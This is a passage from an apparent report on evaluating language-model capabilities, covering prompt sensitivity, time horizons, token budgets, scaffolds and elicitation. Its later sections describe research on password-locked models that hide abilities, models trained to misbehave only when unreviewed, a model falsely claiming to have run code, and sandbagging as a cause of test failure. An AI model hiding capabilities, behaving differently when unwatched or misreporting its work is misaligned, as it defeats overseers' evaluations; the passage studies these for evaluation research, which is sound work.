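Luck inflates this second figure. A program that guessed at random among four options would get 94% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁰) right at least once in ten independent tries. The figure is useful when the user can recognise a right answer, as a programmer with good automatic tests can. Otherwise the user needs some way to choose a prompt from the question alone, and the evaluator should score that method instead.

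Taking the worst result on each question exaggerates in the other direction. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2024) argued for using worst-prompt scores as a lower bound on performance. It reworded individual user questions, and in the results Sadrieh cites, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 9.38% with the worst wordings and 45.48 points higher with the best. Because the rewordings differed from question to question, the 9.38% is best understood as the score of a user who always chose the worst available wording, which few users would do. As Phi-4's results on reworded maths problems showed, a model can be right under most wordings and still fail at least one wording of most questions.

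A low worst score can also come from a bad prompt. Before testing models, Sadrieh removed the template "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", for which the expected answer was "other location". Nobody could guess that label without seeing the list of categories. Keeping the template would have lowered every model's worst score without measuring brittleness.

Sadrieh prefers to measure how much results vary on each question. Questions that a model always gets wrong have no variation, so including them would make a weak model look steady. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variation on only the "solvable" questions, which the model gets right under at least one template. This is sensible, but a lucky guess can make a question count as solvable. If a model guessed independently each time on a yes-or-no test with nine templates, 99.8% of the questions would count as solvable.

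### Why the winning prompt looks better than it is

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 questions. Each measured score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points. Some prompts will score above 50% by luck, and the evaluator who picks the highest is picking the luckiest. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above the truth:

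expected best score ≈ 50% + 1.87 × 5 points ≈ 59%

By the same reasoning, the lowest score will be about 41%. An evaluator who reported the gap between the best and worst scores would report nearly 19 points, even though the prompts are equally good.

The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of questions. The table gives the expected best score when every prompt's true accuracy is 50%.

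| | 5 prompts | 20 prompts | 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions each | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| 1,000 questions each | 52% | 53% | 54% |

Evaluators usually give every prompt the same questions, so the errors in the scores are not independent. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all the scores together, so a prompt can gain an advantage only from answers that switch between right and wrong when the prompt changes. If this switching accounts for half of the variance, as it did for most of the open models in Brittlebench, the standard error relevant to comparing prompts falls from 5 points to about 3.5, and the top-scoring prompt's expected lead over the average prompt falls from about 9 points to 6.6.

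Luck is a poor explanation for model A's 90%. If the prompt's true accuracy were 40%, a score of 90% on 100 questions would be about ten standard errors above it. Even with only ten questions per prompt, the chance that at least one of ten prompts with 40% true accuracy would get nine or more right is about 1.7%.

The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and score it on another. In the example with 20 equal prompts, the winner's expected score on new questions is then the correct 50%. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, describes its use of this practice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff use a small development set of tasks to fix spurious failures and to choose the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set.

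Held-out questions give a fair score for the chosen prompt, which may not be the best one. If one of the 20 prompts had a true accuracy of 60% and the others 50%, picking the top scorer on 100 questions with independent errors would find the better prompt only about 56% of the time. The chosen prompt's held-out score would then average just under 56%, more than four points below the 60% an expert could obtain. Held-out scoring can therefore underestimate the model, which matters when an evaluator is looking for a dangerous capability. Using more questions to choose the prompt reduces this problem. The held-out questions must also stay out of the search, since an evaluator who sees the held-out score and then tries another prompt is using those questions to choose.

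### Estimating all the scores cheaply

Running 100 prompts on every question in a large benchmark is expensive. Polo and colleagues offered a cheaper method, PromptEval, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024). The evaluator runs only some of the combinations of prompt and question, then fits a statistical model to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

P(right) = σ(θₗ − bᵢ)

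where σ is the same S-shaped curve as before, θₗ describes how well prompt l works and bᵢ how hard question i is. The fitted formula predicts the results of the combinations that the evaluator did not run. Averaging the real and predicted results gives an estimated score for each prompt, and from these the evaluator can calculate any quantile.

This works because results under one prompt help predict results under the others. If the model fails a question under five prompts, it will probably fail it under a sixth. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated quantiles across 100 templates with about as many runs as two templates would normally need.

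The simple formula assumes that a prompt that works better for one question works better for all of them. Sadrieh's later results suggest that this is often false, since more than half of the brittleness in those tests came from particular pairings of template and question. This probably has little effect on estimates of a template's average, because many of the mismatches cancel out, but it matters a great deal when choosing a prompt for a particular question.

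### Definitions that build in an average or a threshold

Some recent definitions of capability include one of these scores. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the mean in a study of whether researchers can transfer capabilities between models. In their definition, a capability is present in a model M if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is the score on query q with prompt p, E is the average over queries and prompts, and τ is a baseline. They add in words that the average must be significantly above the baseline and robust to minor changes in the meaning of the queries and prompts.

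Both models in the example have a high enough average if the baseline is 25%, the score from guessing among four options. Model B also clearly meets the robustness requirement. Model A's scores range from 40% to 90%, and the definition sets no numerical limit on variation. Readers could therefore disagree about whether A has the capability, because even its worst score is above the baseline but its scores depend so much on the wording.

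Balasubramanian and colleagues also distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. In one experiment, they took the internal change associated with step-by-step reasoning in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, adapted it to a 7-billion-parameter one and added it while the smaller model ran. The smaller model's accuracy on MATH rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. A model can therefore have a latent capability even when its average under ordinary prompts is low. Model A would be a similar case with τ at 50%, since its average is below τ but one prompt gets 90%.

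Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*, define capability separately for each problem. They estimate the probability P(q) that a model solves problem q in one attempt, and sort problems into three groups:

- If P(q) is below about 0.023, the model is incapable of solving the problem.
- If P(q) is at least 0.125, it is capable.
- Anything between counts as a transitional state.

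The lower limit is roughly the highest success rate plausible after 128 failures in a row. The upper limit comes from a budget of eight attempts, since 8 × 0.125 gives one expected success. This is a generous standard for a capability they call reliable. At P(q) = 0.125, all eight attempts fail 34% of the time (0.875⁸), and a program that guessed among four options would count as able to answer every question. Guessing isn't a problem in their own tests, which require exact answers to unfamiliar algebra problems.

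Fixed limits can make gradual progress look sudden. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each right independently with probability s, then P(q) = s⁵. This is 0.0024 at s = 0.3, which counts as "incapable", and 0.168 at s = 0.7, which counts as "capable". The verdict moves from "incapable" to "capable" as s rises from 0.47 to 0.66. Wang and colleagues trained models only on single steps and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The product of the success rates on the individual steps predicted success on whole problems well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96.

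These probabilities come from repeated attempts at one wording. To include other wordings, an evaluator would have to decide whether P(q) is the average across wordings or the highest value for any one of them, the same choice as with models A and B.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) treats capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, called capability slices. The items in a slice share the information available, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it and the required answer format. A single failure is too noisy to show a weakness, and a whole benchmark mixes too many kinds of item. The paper doesn't give a numerical threshold for stability.

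Their own training runs show why the form of the answer belongs in that list. After further training, a model's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by 47% to 25.14. Its outputs often contained the right answer followed by more text, because a mistake in the training setup had kept it from learning when to stop. Correcting the mistake, with the same training data, raised the score to 66.44, higher than before the further training. If model A's nine low scores had a similar cause, averaging them with the 90% would produce a number that depends on both whether the model can answer the questions and whether it stops after answering.

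### Separating what users want from how they phrase it

A model's answers to a set of prompts can vary because users want different things, because they phrase the same request differently, or because the model samples its output. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, measure these three sources of variation separately. They say a model has a "world model" if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of answers and prompts with different intents produce different distributions. These requirements are close to Harding and Sharadin's two conditions for an attempt, if those conditions are restated to compare distributions of answers.

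Kunievsky and Evans extract a number v from each answer and scale it so that its total variance is 1. If I is the user's intent and p a prompt that expresses it, the variance splits into three shares:

- Purpose sensitivity: PS = Var(E[v | I]), how much the average answer changes with the intent.
- Articulation sensitivity: AS = E[Var(E[v | p] | I)], how much it changes with the phrasing of the same intent.
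- Model uncertainty: MU = E[Var(v | p)], how much answers to an identical prompt vary.

They also report PS/(PS + AS), the share of the explainable variation that comes from intent. This ratio excludes the randomness in the model's answers to a fixed prompt.

The researchers rephrased each question by having GPT-4o mini translate it through two other languages and back into English. The same model checked that each version kept the original intent, and a program selected the 50 most varied versions. The researchers asked each version with three different values, such as the number of deliveries on a route, and collected 50 answers for each combination of version and value. This gave 7,500 answers per task from each model, across 15 tasks and five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

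Model uncertainty was the largest share for all five models, which is unsurprising because many of the questions had no single right answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model generally had the highest purpose sensitivity, but larger models were also slightly more sensitive to phrasing. The 70-billion-parameter model had the highest PS/(PS + AS) in four of the five subject areas, though often by a small margin.

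One question was how many ten-foot trucks a person should rent to move a given number of boxes. The number of boxes hardly affected the 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers, but phrasing accounted for only about 0.4% of the variance. A test that measured only stability under rewording would therefore have given the model a high score.

The shares depend on which intents the evaluator compares. Suppose a model estimates five minutes per delivery, and its average answer varies between phrasings with a standard deviation of five minutes. If the questions ask about 5, 6 and 7 deliveries, PS/(PS + AS) is 40%. If they ask about 5, 10 and 15, it is 94%, although the model has not changed. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing models on the same set of questions.

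It also measures consistency without checking correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans make clear. A model whose totals are always ten too high would score as well as one that adds correctly. To judge capability, an evaluator also needs a success criterion.

### How the threshold changes a time horizon

METR's time horizons, a prominent measure of AI progress, show how much the choice of threshold can matter. They summarise results across tasks of different lengths, whereas the earlier examples used different prompts. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then fits a curve for each model that relates the chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Neither horizon measures how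 long the model itself can work.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the calculation. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the original curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α rises with the model's capability and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.5 and then to 0.8 shows that the 50% horizon is 2^(ln 4/β) times as long as the 80% one.

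tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The higher threshold makes the horizon about 5.5 times shorter. It can also change a ranking. Before GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 had the longest 50% horizon, at 1 hour 50 minutes, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 1 hour 32 minutes. But o3 and Claude Opus 4 shared the longest 80% horizon, at 20 minutes.

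Horizons are now much longer. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from newer and harder tasks, with 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

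If success falls with task length as it did for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five hours. This ratio of 5.5 may differ for newer models and tasks, but there is some reason to expect it to be similar, because Nguyen and Fithian found that using the same β for every model predicted held-out results better than separate values on 11 of 12 measures. At the current doubling time, horizons grow by a factor of 5.5 in about nine months, so someone who requires 80% success would date the arrival of day-long tasks about nine months later than someone who requires 50%.

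Time horizons are difficult to measure at success rates much above 80%. GPT-5's two figures imply a 90% horizon of about nine minutes and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and because a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. The 80% figures are already uncertain. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) estimated that they should perhaps be about 20% higher, but could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%.

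Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Within that range, a small change in the success rate or the threshold therefore changes the horizon a lot. GPT-5's 25 minutes is near the top of the range and the implied nine minutes is well inside it, so both figures are less reliable than the 50% horizon.

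A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its chance on any one of them can be far from even. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. When a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. That figure would be about 60% if the fitted curve were right and the attempts were independent. Someone with a particular task to delegate would therefore usually learn more from a few trial runs on it than from the model's time horizon.

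## How do evaluators draw out a capability that ordinary prompts miss?

When a model fails a test, an evaluator can change the conditions and run the test again. Elicitation is the search for the conditions under which the model performs best. The table lists the main methods, starting with those that change the original test least.

| Method | Obstacle it can remove | When it begins to add ability |
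|---|---|---|
| Fixing format, scoring or software | The model has the answer but gets no credit for it | When the scorer gives credit without checking the answer |
| Rewording | The model misunderstands or declines the request | When the new wording contains a plan or part of the answer |
| Worked examples | The model doesn't know what kind of answer to give | When the examples teach the rule |
| Room to reason | The model has to stop before it finishes | Hardly ever, but any claim about the model should state the budget |
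| Repeated sampling | One run goes wrong by chance | When someone or something else picks out the right answer |
| Tools | The model can't open a file or run a program | When the tools or the surrounding code do the part under test |
| Fine-tuning | Earlier training left habits that hide the ability | When the training data teach the skill |

The order is rough, because a prompt that contains a French dictionary helps a model translate far more than fine-tuning on one translated sentence does.

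### Repairing the test

Small faults in the software around a model can hide what it can do. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the standard setup. In another test, the benchmark's prompt asked the model to abstain, but the surrounding software's prompt encouraged it to return as much as possible. Few people would object to fixing either problem, since a missing package, for example, has nothing to do with how much a model knows about security.

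The company hosting a model may also run a degraded version of it, for example by storing its parameters less precisely. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

Lenient scoring can instead make a model seem more capable than it is. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) examines a test of agents, models that use software to carry out tasks over many steps. The judge gave points for the form of an agent's report and never compared the submitted values with the correct ones, so a model could score well with wrong numbers.

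Rewording a prompt can remove obstacles unrelated to the task. Greenblatt and colleagues mention research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Deleting the introduction leaves the question unchanged, so a better answer without it shows that the model already had the ability.

The effect of worked examples is harder to judge. They greatly improved GPT-4's addition in base 9, perhaps partly by teaching it the method, but lowered GPT-5.4's score on contract clauses. An evaluator who adds help to a prompt should therefore also test the model without it.

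### More tokens and more submissions

An agent may need hundreds of steps to finish a task, but most tests stop it after a fixed number of tokens. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, often far more than usual (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Runs this long exceed what a model can read at once, so the researchers' software replaced older text with the model's own summary.

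Extra tokens give the model no new information about the problem, so they are unlikely to supply the ability being tested. But success with 10 million tokens shows only that the model can do the task with that many, which may be more than some users can afford.

McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to the same problem. In one condition, the software reported whether each answer was right, while in the other it only confirmed that it had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, resubmission added 25.2 points to the score with feedback and 9.3 without it. The reported ratios imply that scores rose from about 24% to about 50% with feedback and 33% without.

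If a problem has few possible answers, a model that is told whether each answer is correct can solve it by repeated guessing. The sum of two two-digit numbers lies between 20 and 198, so a program that submitted 20, then 21, and so on would solve every such problem within 179 submissions without calculating the sum.

Even the condition without feedback has this weakness, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right. When they scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models repair real software, because models kept their correct answers.

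The generous rule suits a programmer with good tests, but the score for the first or last answer is a better guide for a patient with a medical question.

### Tools and the code around a model

Researchers often call a harness a scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on questions for general assistants, which may require searching the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third had the model write a complete plan before acting.

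At the harder of two levels, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. That figure excludes runs that crashed because of a software fault. When Starace counted those runs as wrong, the gap was 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the gap.

With the crashed runs left out, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds at this level than the smaller Claude models did, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores was only 6 points. Starace's interval for that gap narrowly excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real effect because a gap calculated this way can never be negative.

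Starace cites two scores for an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a test of fixing software: 33% with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. So a published score may be far below what the same model can reach.

A scaffold can also do the task itself. In the benchmark from *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, agents had to collect data from an unreliable source. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows, fetched every page of results and submitted the report. The language models Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 points, and a program with no language model scored 96.8. An evaluator can check for this by running the scaffold with a simple program in place of the model. If the program does nearly as well, the score is poor evidence of what the model can do.

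### Hiding an ability behind a password

Fine-tuning can undo habits from earlier training, such as declining requests or imitating poor work. Evaluators cannot easily tell whether fine-tuning has brought out an ordinary model's full capability, because nobody knows how well the model could do.

Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned these "password-locked" models without the password and measured how much of the performance returned.

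Suppose a model scores L while locked, C with the password and E after elicitation. The share of the hidden performance that elicitation has recovered is

(E − L) / (C − L)

If a password-locked model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 45% after elicitation without it, then elicitation has recovered 35 of the 40 percentage points hidden by the lock, or 87.5%. Nobody can calculate this share for an ordinary model, because its full capability is unknown.

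The locked models all had about 7 billion parameters. The table shows the four main tasks and what happened when Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on good demonstrations.

| Task | Locked model | Weak model it imitated | Source of demonstrations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek Coder | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 | Close to the password score, with most of the gain often from one demonstration |
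| Competition maths | DeepSeek Math | Pythia 1B | GPT-4 | Same as for programs |
| Explaining errors in programs | DeepSeek Coder | Pythia 1B | Reference explanations | Fast gains, but well short of the password score |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral | Pythia 7B | Correct answers | Close to the password score after a few hundred demonstrations |

One demonstration is far too little to teach a model competition maths, so most of the recovered performance must already have been in the model. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions need more demonstrations because each demonstration is less informative and easier to memorise. The answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, while a full solution shows how to set out the problem, how carefully to work and when to stop.

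The models fell short on explaining errors, probably because the demonstrations were worse than the explanations they could already write. Their hidden skill came from reinforcement learning, which had made their explanations better than the reference ones. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from the model that had supplied the hidden skill, the models came very close to the score they reached with the password.

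Poor demonstrations recovered less. Fine-tuning on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, made the locked models better than Llama 7B but often left them far below their password scores, and adding more of the same demonstrations didn't bring them up to those scores. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they argue that their result weakens the conclusions from such tests. The problem will be worse for any skill in which a model surpasses the people who write its demonstrations.

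Demonstrations in one subject often unlocked others. Training on some of the maths problems restored performance on the rest, and training on programs helped with maths, even when the subjects had different passwords. Demonstrations from a subject outside the locked ones were not very effective. An evaluator may therefore not need examples of the most dangerous version of a task, but the examples should probably come from the area where the model's ability is hidden.

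### Rewards without demonstrations

When nobody can demonstrate a task well but someone can recognise success, evaluators can use reinforcement learning instead. In one version, Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers in each of 50 rounds and trained it on the best 64 each time. This and a similar method recovered most of the hidden performance in writing programs and explaining errors.

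Rewards worked much less well in maths, because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is very bad at it. If only one answer in 10,000 is right, a batch of 640 has about a 6% chance of containing one, so most batches contain no correct answer to reinforce. If a model seldom produces the right behaviour, its ability may stay hidden even after a lot of reinforcement learning.

A check by Greenblatt and colleagues suggests that some of the locks were weak. They fine-tuned the locked models on answers from the weak models, which were no better than those the locked models already gave. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so a little of the recovery in the other experiments may come from disturbing the lock, regardless of what the demonstrations contained.

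### A lock that resists prompting

*The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, tests elicitation on models with a stronger lock. They made the lock with circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts the internal states behind particular outputs.

On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the ordinary password-locked models and the new ones, while activation steering failed. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the new models. The researchers found signs that combining methods helps, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

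In *The Elicitation Game*, prompting drew out capabilities more easily on multiple-choice questions than on programming tasks. This may be because a prompt only has to tip the model towards one of a few options, while a working program requires hundreds of correct tokens in a row. In Greenblatt and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, however, multiple-choice questions needed the most demonstrations. A method that does well on one kind of task may do badly on another, so evaluators should test it on tasks like the one they care about.

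The recommendation to fine-tune is hard for outside auditors to follow, because they often have only a chat window. For programming tasks, their failure to find a working prompt may be only weak evidence of what the model's developer could get it to do.

### Do artificial locks resemble natural ones?

A password is a simple condition, and naturally hidden capabilities may depend on the context in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues also note that they had specially trained the strong behaviour into most of their models, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. The weak behaviour came from models trained to imitate the strong ones, so reinforcement learning had some successes to build on. Naturally hidden capabilities may lack both advantages and so be harder to draw out.

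The researchers also worried that a lock added by fine-tuning might be only superficial, so they trained very small networks, with 18 million parameters, to apply up to 32 simple functions to a row of numbers. Some networks had the lock from the beginning of training, while others learned all the functions first and acquired the lock later. Those locked from the beginning needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the total was still small. This is reassuring, though applying these functions is much simpler than writing software.

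Kane and colleagues studied hidden behaviours rather than capabilities, and used one method on both artificial and natural cases. They trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the responses. Ten kinds of prompt designed to expose the behaviour could not distinguish these models from harmless ones. Fine-tuning on open examples of the behaviour could distinguish them when it changed only 5% of the parameters, because the models with a hidden behaviour then showed more of it than the harmless ones.

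The natural cases were the Qwen model that falsely claimed to have run code and Gemma 3 27B, which tends to write as if distressed after several turns of conversation. Gemma learned to write this way openly when fine-tuning updated 5% of the trainable parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with birds. The same method worked on both kinds of case, which is some evidence that artificial locks are a fair stand-in for natural cases. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

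Many natural failures have more ordinary causes than a password, such as a missing software package, a token limit or a misleading clause. Password-locked models are therefore most useful for finding methods that don't work. If a method can't recover an ability that researchers hid on purpose, evaluators have little reason to trust it elsewhere. A method that succeeds may still miss an ability hidden in another way, especially if a developer deliberately made the model resist fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues did not study that case.

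### How AISI runs elicitation experiments

Because evaluators can change so many things, they can easily find an improvement that is only luck or can't be repeated. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist for avoiding this. Researchers following it set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep test data from leaking into development. They also look for glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try all the prompting techniques that might help. They report the methods that failed so that colleagues don't repeat them.

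The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cites AISI's protocol for dividing the tasks into three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of two to five items, which the evaluator reads closely to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set, typically 70% to 80% of the items, for trying out prompts and settings.
- An evaluation set, typically 20% to 30%, which nobody looks at until the tuning is complete.

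Scoring a prompt on questions that weren't used to choose it prevents upward bias, but leaves few questions for the final score. With 100 questions, the evaluation set has only 20 to 30, and a score near 50% has a standard error of 9 to 11 percentage points, so a real gain of ten points could easily go undetected. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set matters more, so an evaluator with thousands of questions can keep a much larger share for the final test.

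Evaluators need to set up the baseline as carefully as the new method. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent runs has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five. An evaluator who compared five runs with a new scaffold against one run without it could therefore credit the scaffold with a gain that came entirely from the extra runs.

The Network also asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect, including settings they discarded. Readers can then judge how much effort the evaluator put in, but not whether the evaluator's methods were good. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits whether academic papers disclose conditions such as reasoning effort, tools and prompting strategy. It warns that a paper can disclose its prompting strategy and still have used poor prompts.

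How much elicitation evaluators should do also depends on who might use the model. AISI uses elicitation experiments to estimate what malicious actors with different levels of skill and computing power could achieve. A capability that appears only after weeks of expert work matters if evaluators are worried about a well-funded group, but much less if they are worried about an amateur.

### What more effort buys

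AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An evaluator can measure elicitation effort exactly when it consists of tokens, but the effort of trying out ideas is hard to measure. The table shows the average gains that McFadyen and colleagues found when they raised the token budget from the top of the usual range to their own limit. The last column divides each gain by log₁₀ of the factor by which the budget grew, to give the gain per tenfold increase.

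| | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

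TerminalBench's small gain is misleading because the budget rose by only about a third. Its gain per tenfold increase is nearly as large as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench scores hardly improved with more than 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

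The gain from a larger token budget depends heavily on the starting budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro improved by about 25% when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the small gains in the table, because most of that improvement came before the top of the usual range.

In cybersecurity, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found that success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

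s(t) ≈ s(t₀) + k · log₂(t/t₀)

Here s(t) is the success rate with t tokens, t₀ is a starting budget and k is the gain from each doubling of the budget. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so k is about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

Short runs can look more efficient than long ones. If every run used its full budget, the model in this example would need on average 40 million tokens per success with the small budget (2 million/0.05) and 167 million with the large one (50 million/0.3). An evaluator could replace one long run with 25 short ones, and if each had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one would succeed 72% of the time.

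But if the 5% comes from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, the chances are not independent, and repeating short runs would never solve the other tasks. In AISI's tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, which suggests that some tasks need long runs. The average run at 50 million tokens cost around $10, so the main expense is repeating such runs over many tasks.

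The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' 80% time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI therefore recommends reporting a curve of performance against budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score there is only a lower bound on the model's capability.

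Other people will keep finding better ways to draw out a model's capabilities after the evaluator stops. Redwood Research doubts that a developer can imitate the efforts of the whole machine-learning research community, and suggests forecasting improvements and repeating the evaluations as new methods appear. If a later test finds a dangerous capability, a company can restrict access to a model it offers through a website, but it can't take back parameters it has already published.

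## When does repeated failure show that a model cannot do the task?

Suppose an evaluator runs a test 300 times and the model fails every time. If each run had the same independent chance p of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%. For n failures and no successes, the limit is:

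p < 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A success rate just under 1% would produce nearly 10,000 successes in a million uses. An evaluator would need about three million failures in a row to show that the rate is below one in a million.

Even the 1% limit is too low if the runs are not independent. Suppose the 300 runs are three attempts at each of 100 problems. In Nguyen and Fithian's data on time horizons, repeated attempts at a task usually all succeeded or all failed, so the second and third attempts may add little information. If they add none, the 300 failures count as only 100, and the limit rises to about 3%.

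The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test. If ten of the 300 prompts were in French, the success rate in French could be as high as 26%. The test can also miss a capability that depends on one unusual phrase. Suppose a model always does the task when the prompt contains a certain phrase and never does it otherwise, and one ordinary prompt in ten million contains that phrase. The evaluator would almost certainly see 300 failures and correctly conclude that fewer than 1% of ordinary prompts succeed. But anyone who knew the phrase could get the model to do the task every time, and could tell others the phrase.

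For a capability like this, the number of failures matters less than how good the search was. Let π be the evaluator's estimate, before the search, of the chance that the model has the capability, and let d be the chance that the search would find it if it were there. After an unsuccessful search, the chance that the model has it is

π(1 − d) / (1 − πd)

Suppose the probability π that the model can do the task is 50% before the search, and the probability d that the search would find the ability if it exists is 80%. A failed search then lowers the probability that the model can do the task to about 17%. Repeating the same search may hardly lower it further, because whatever made the first search miss the ability will probably make the next one miss it too. Evaluators can estimate d by trying their method on models with deliberately hidden abilities, such as password-locked models, but the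 estimate will be too high if natural capabilities are harder to find than the hidden ones.

### Four causes of failure

A model can fail because it lacks the ability, misunderstands the request, refuses, or deliberately does worse than it can (often called sandbagging). Each cause should produce a different pattern of results when the evaluator makes small changes to the test.

| Cause | Typical outputs | Change that should help |
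|---|---|---|
| Inability | More errors on harder problems | An easier problem |
| Misunderstanding | Right answers to a different question | A clearer wording or one worked example |
| Refusal | Declining, changing the subject or giving only warnings | A harmless problem that needs the same skill |
| Deliberate underperformance | Plausible mistakes that don't follow difficulty | Removing the model's reason to do badly |

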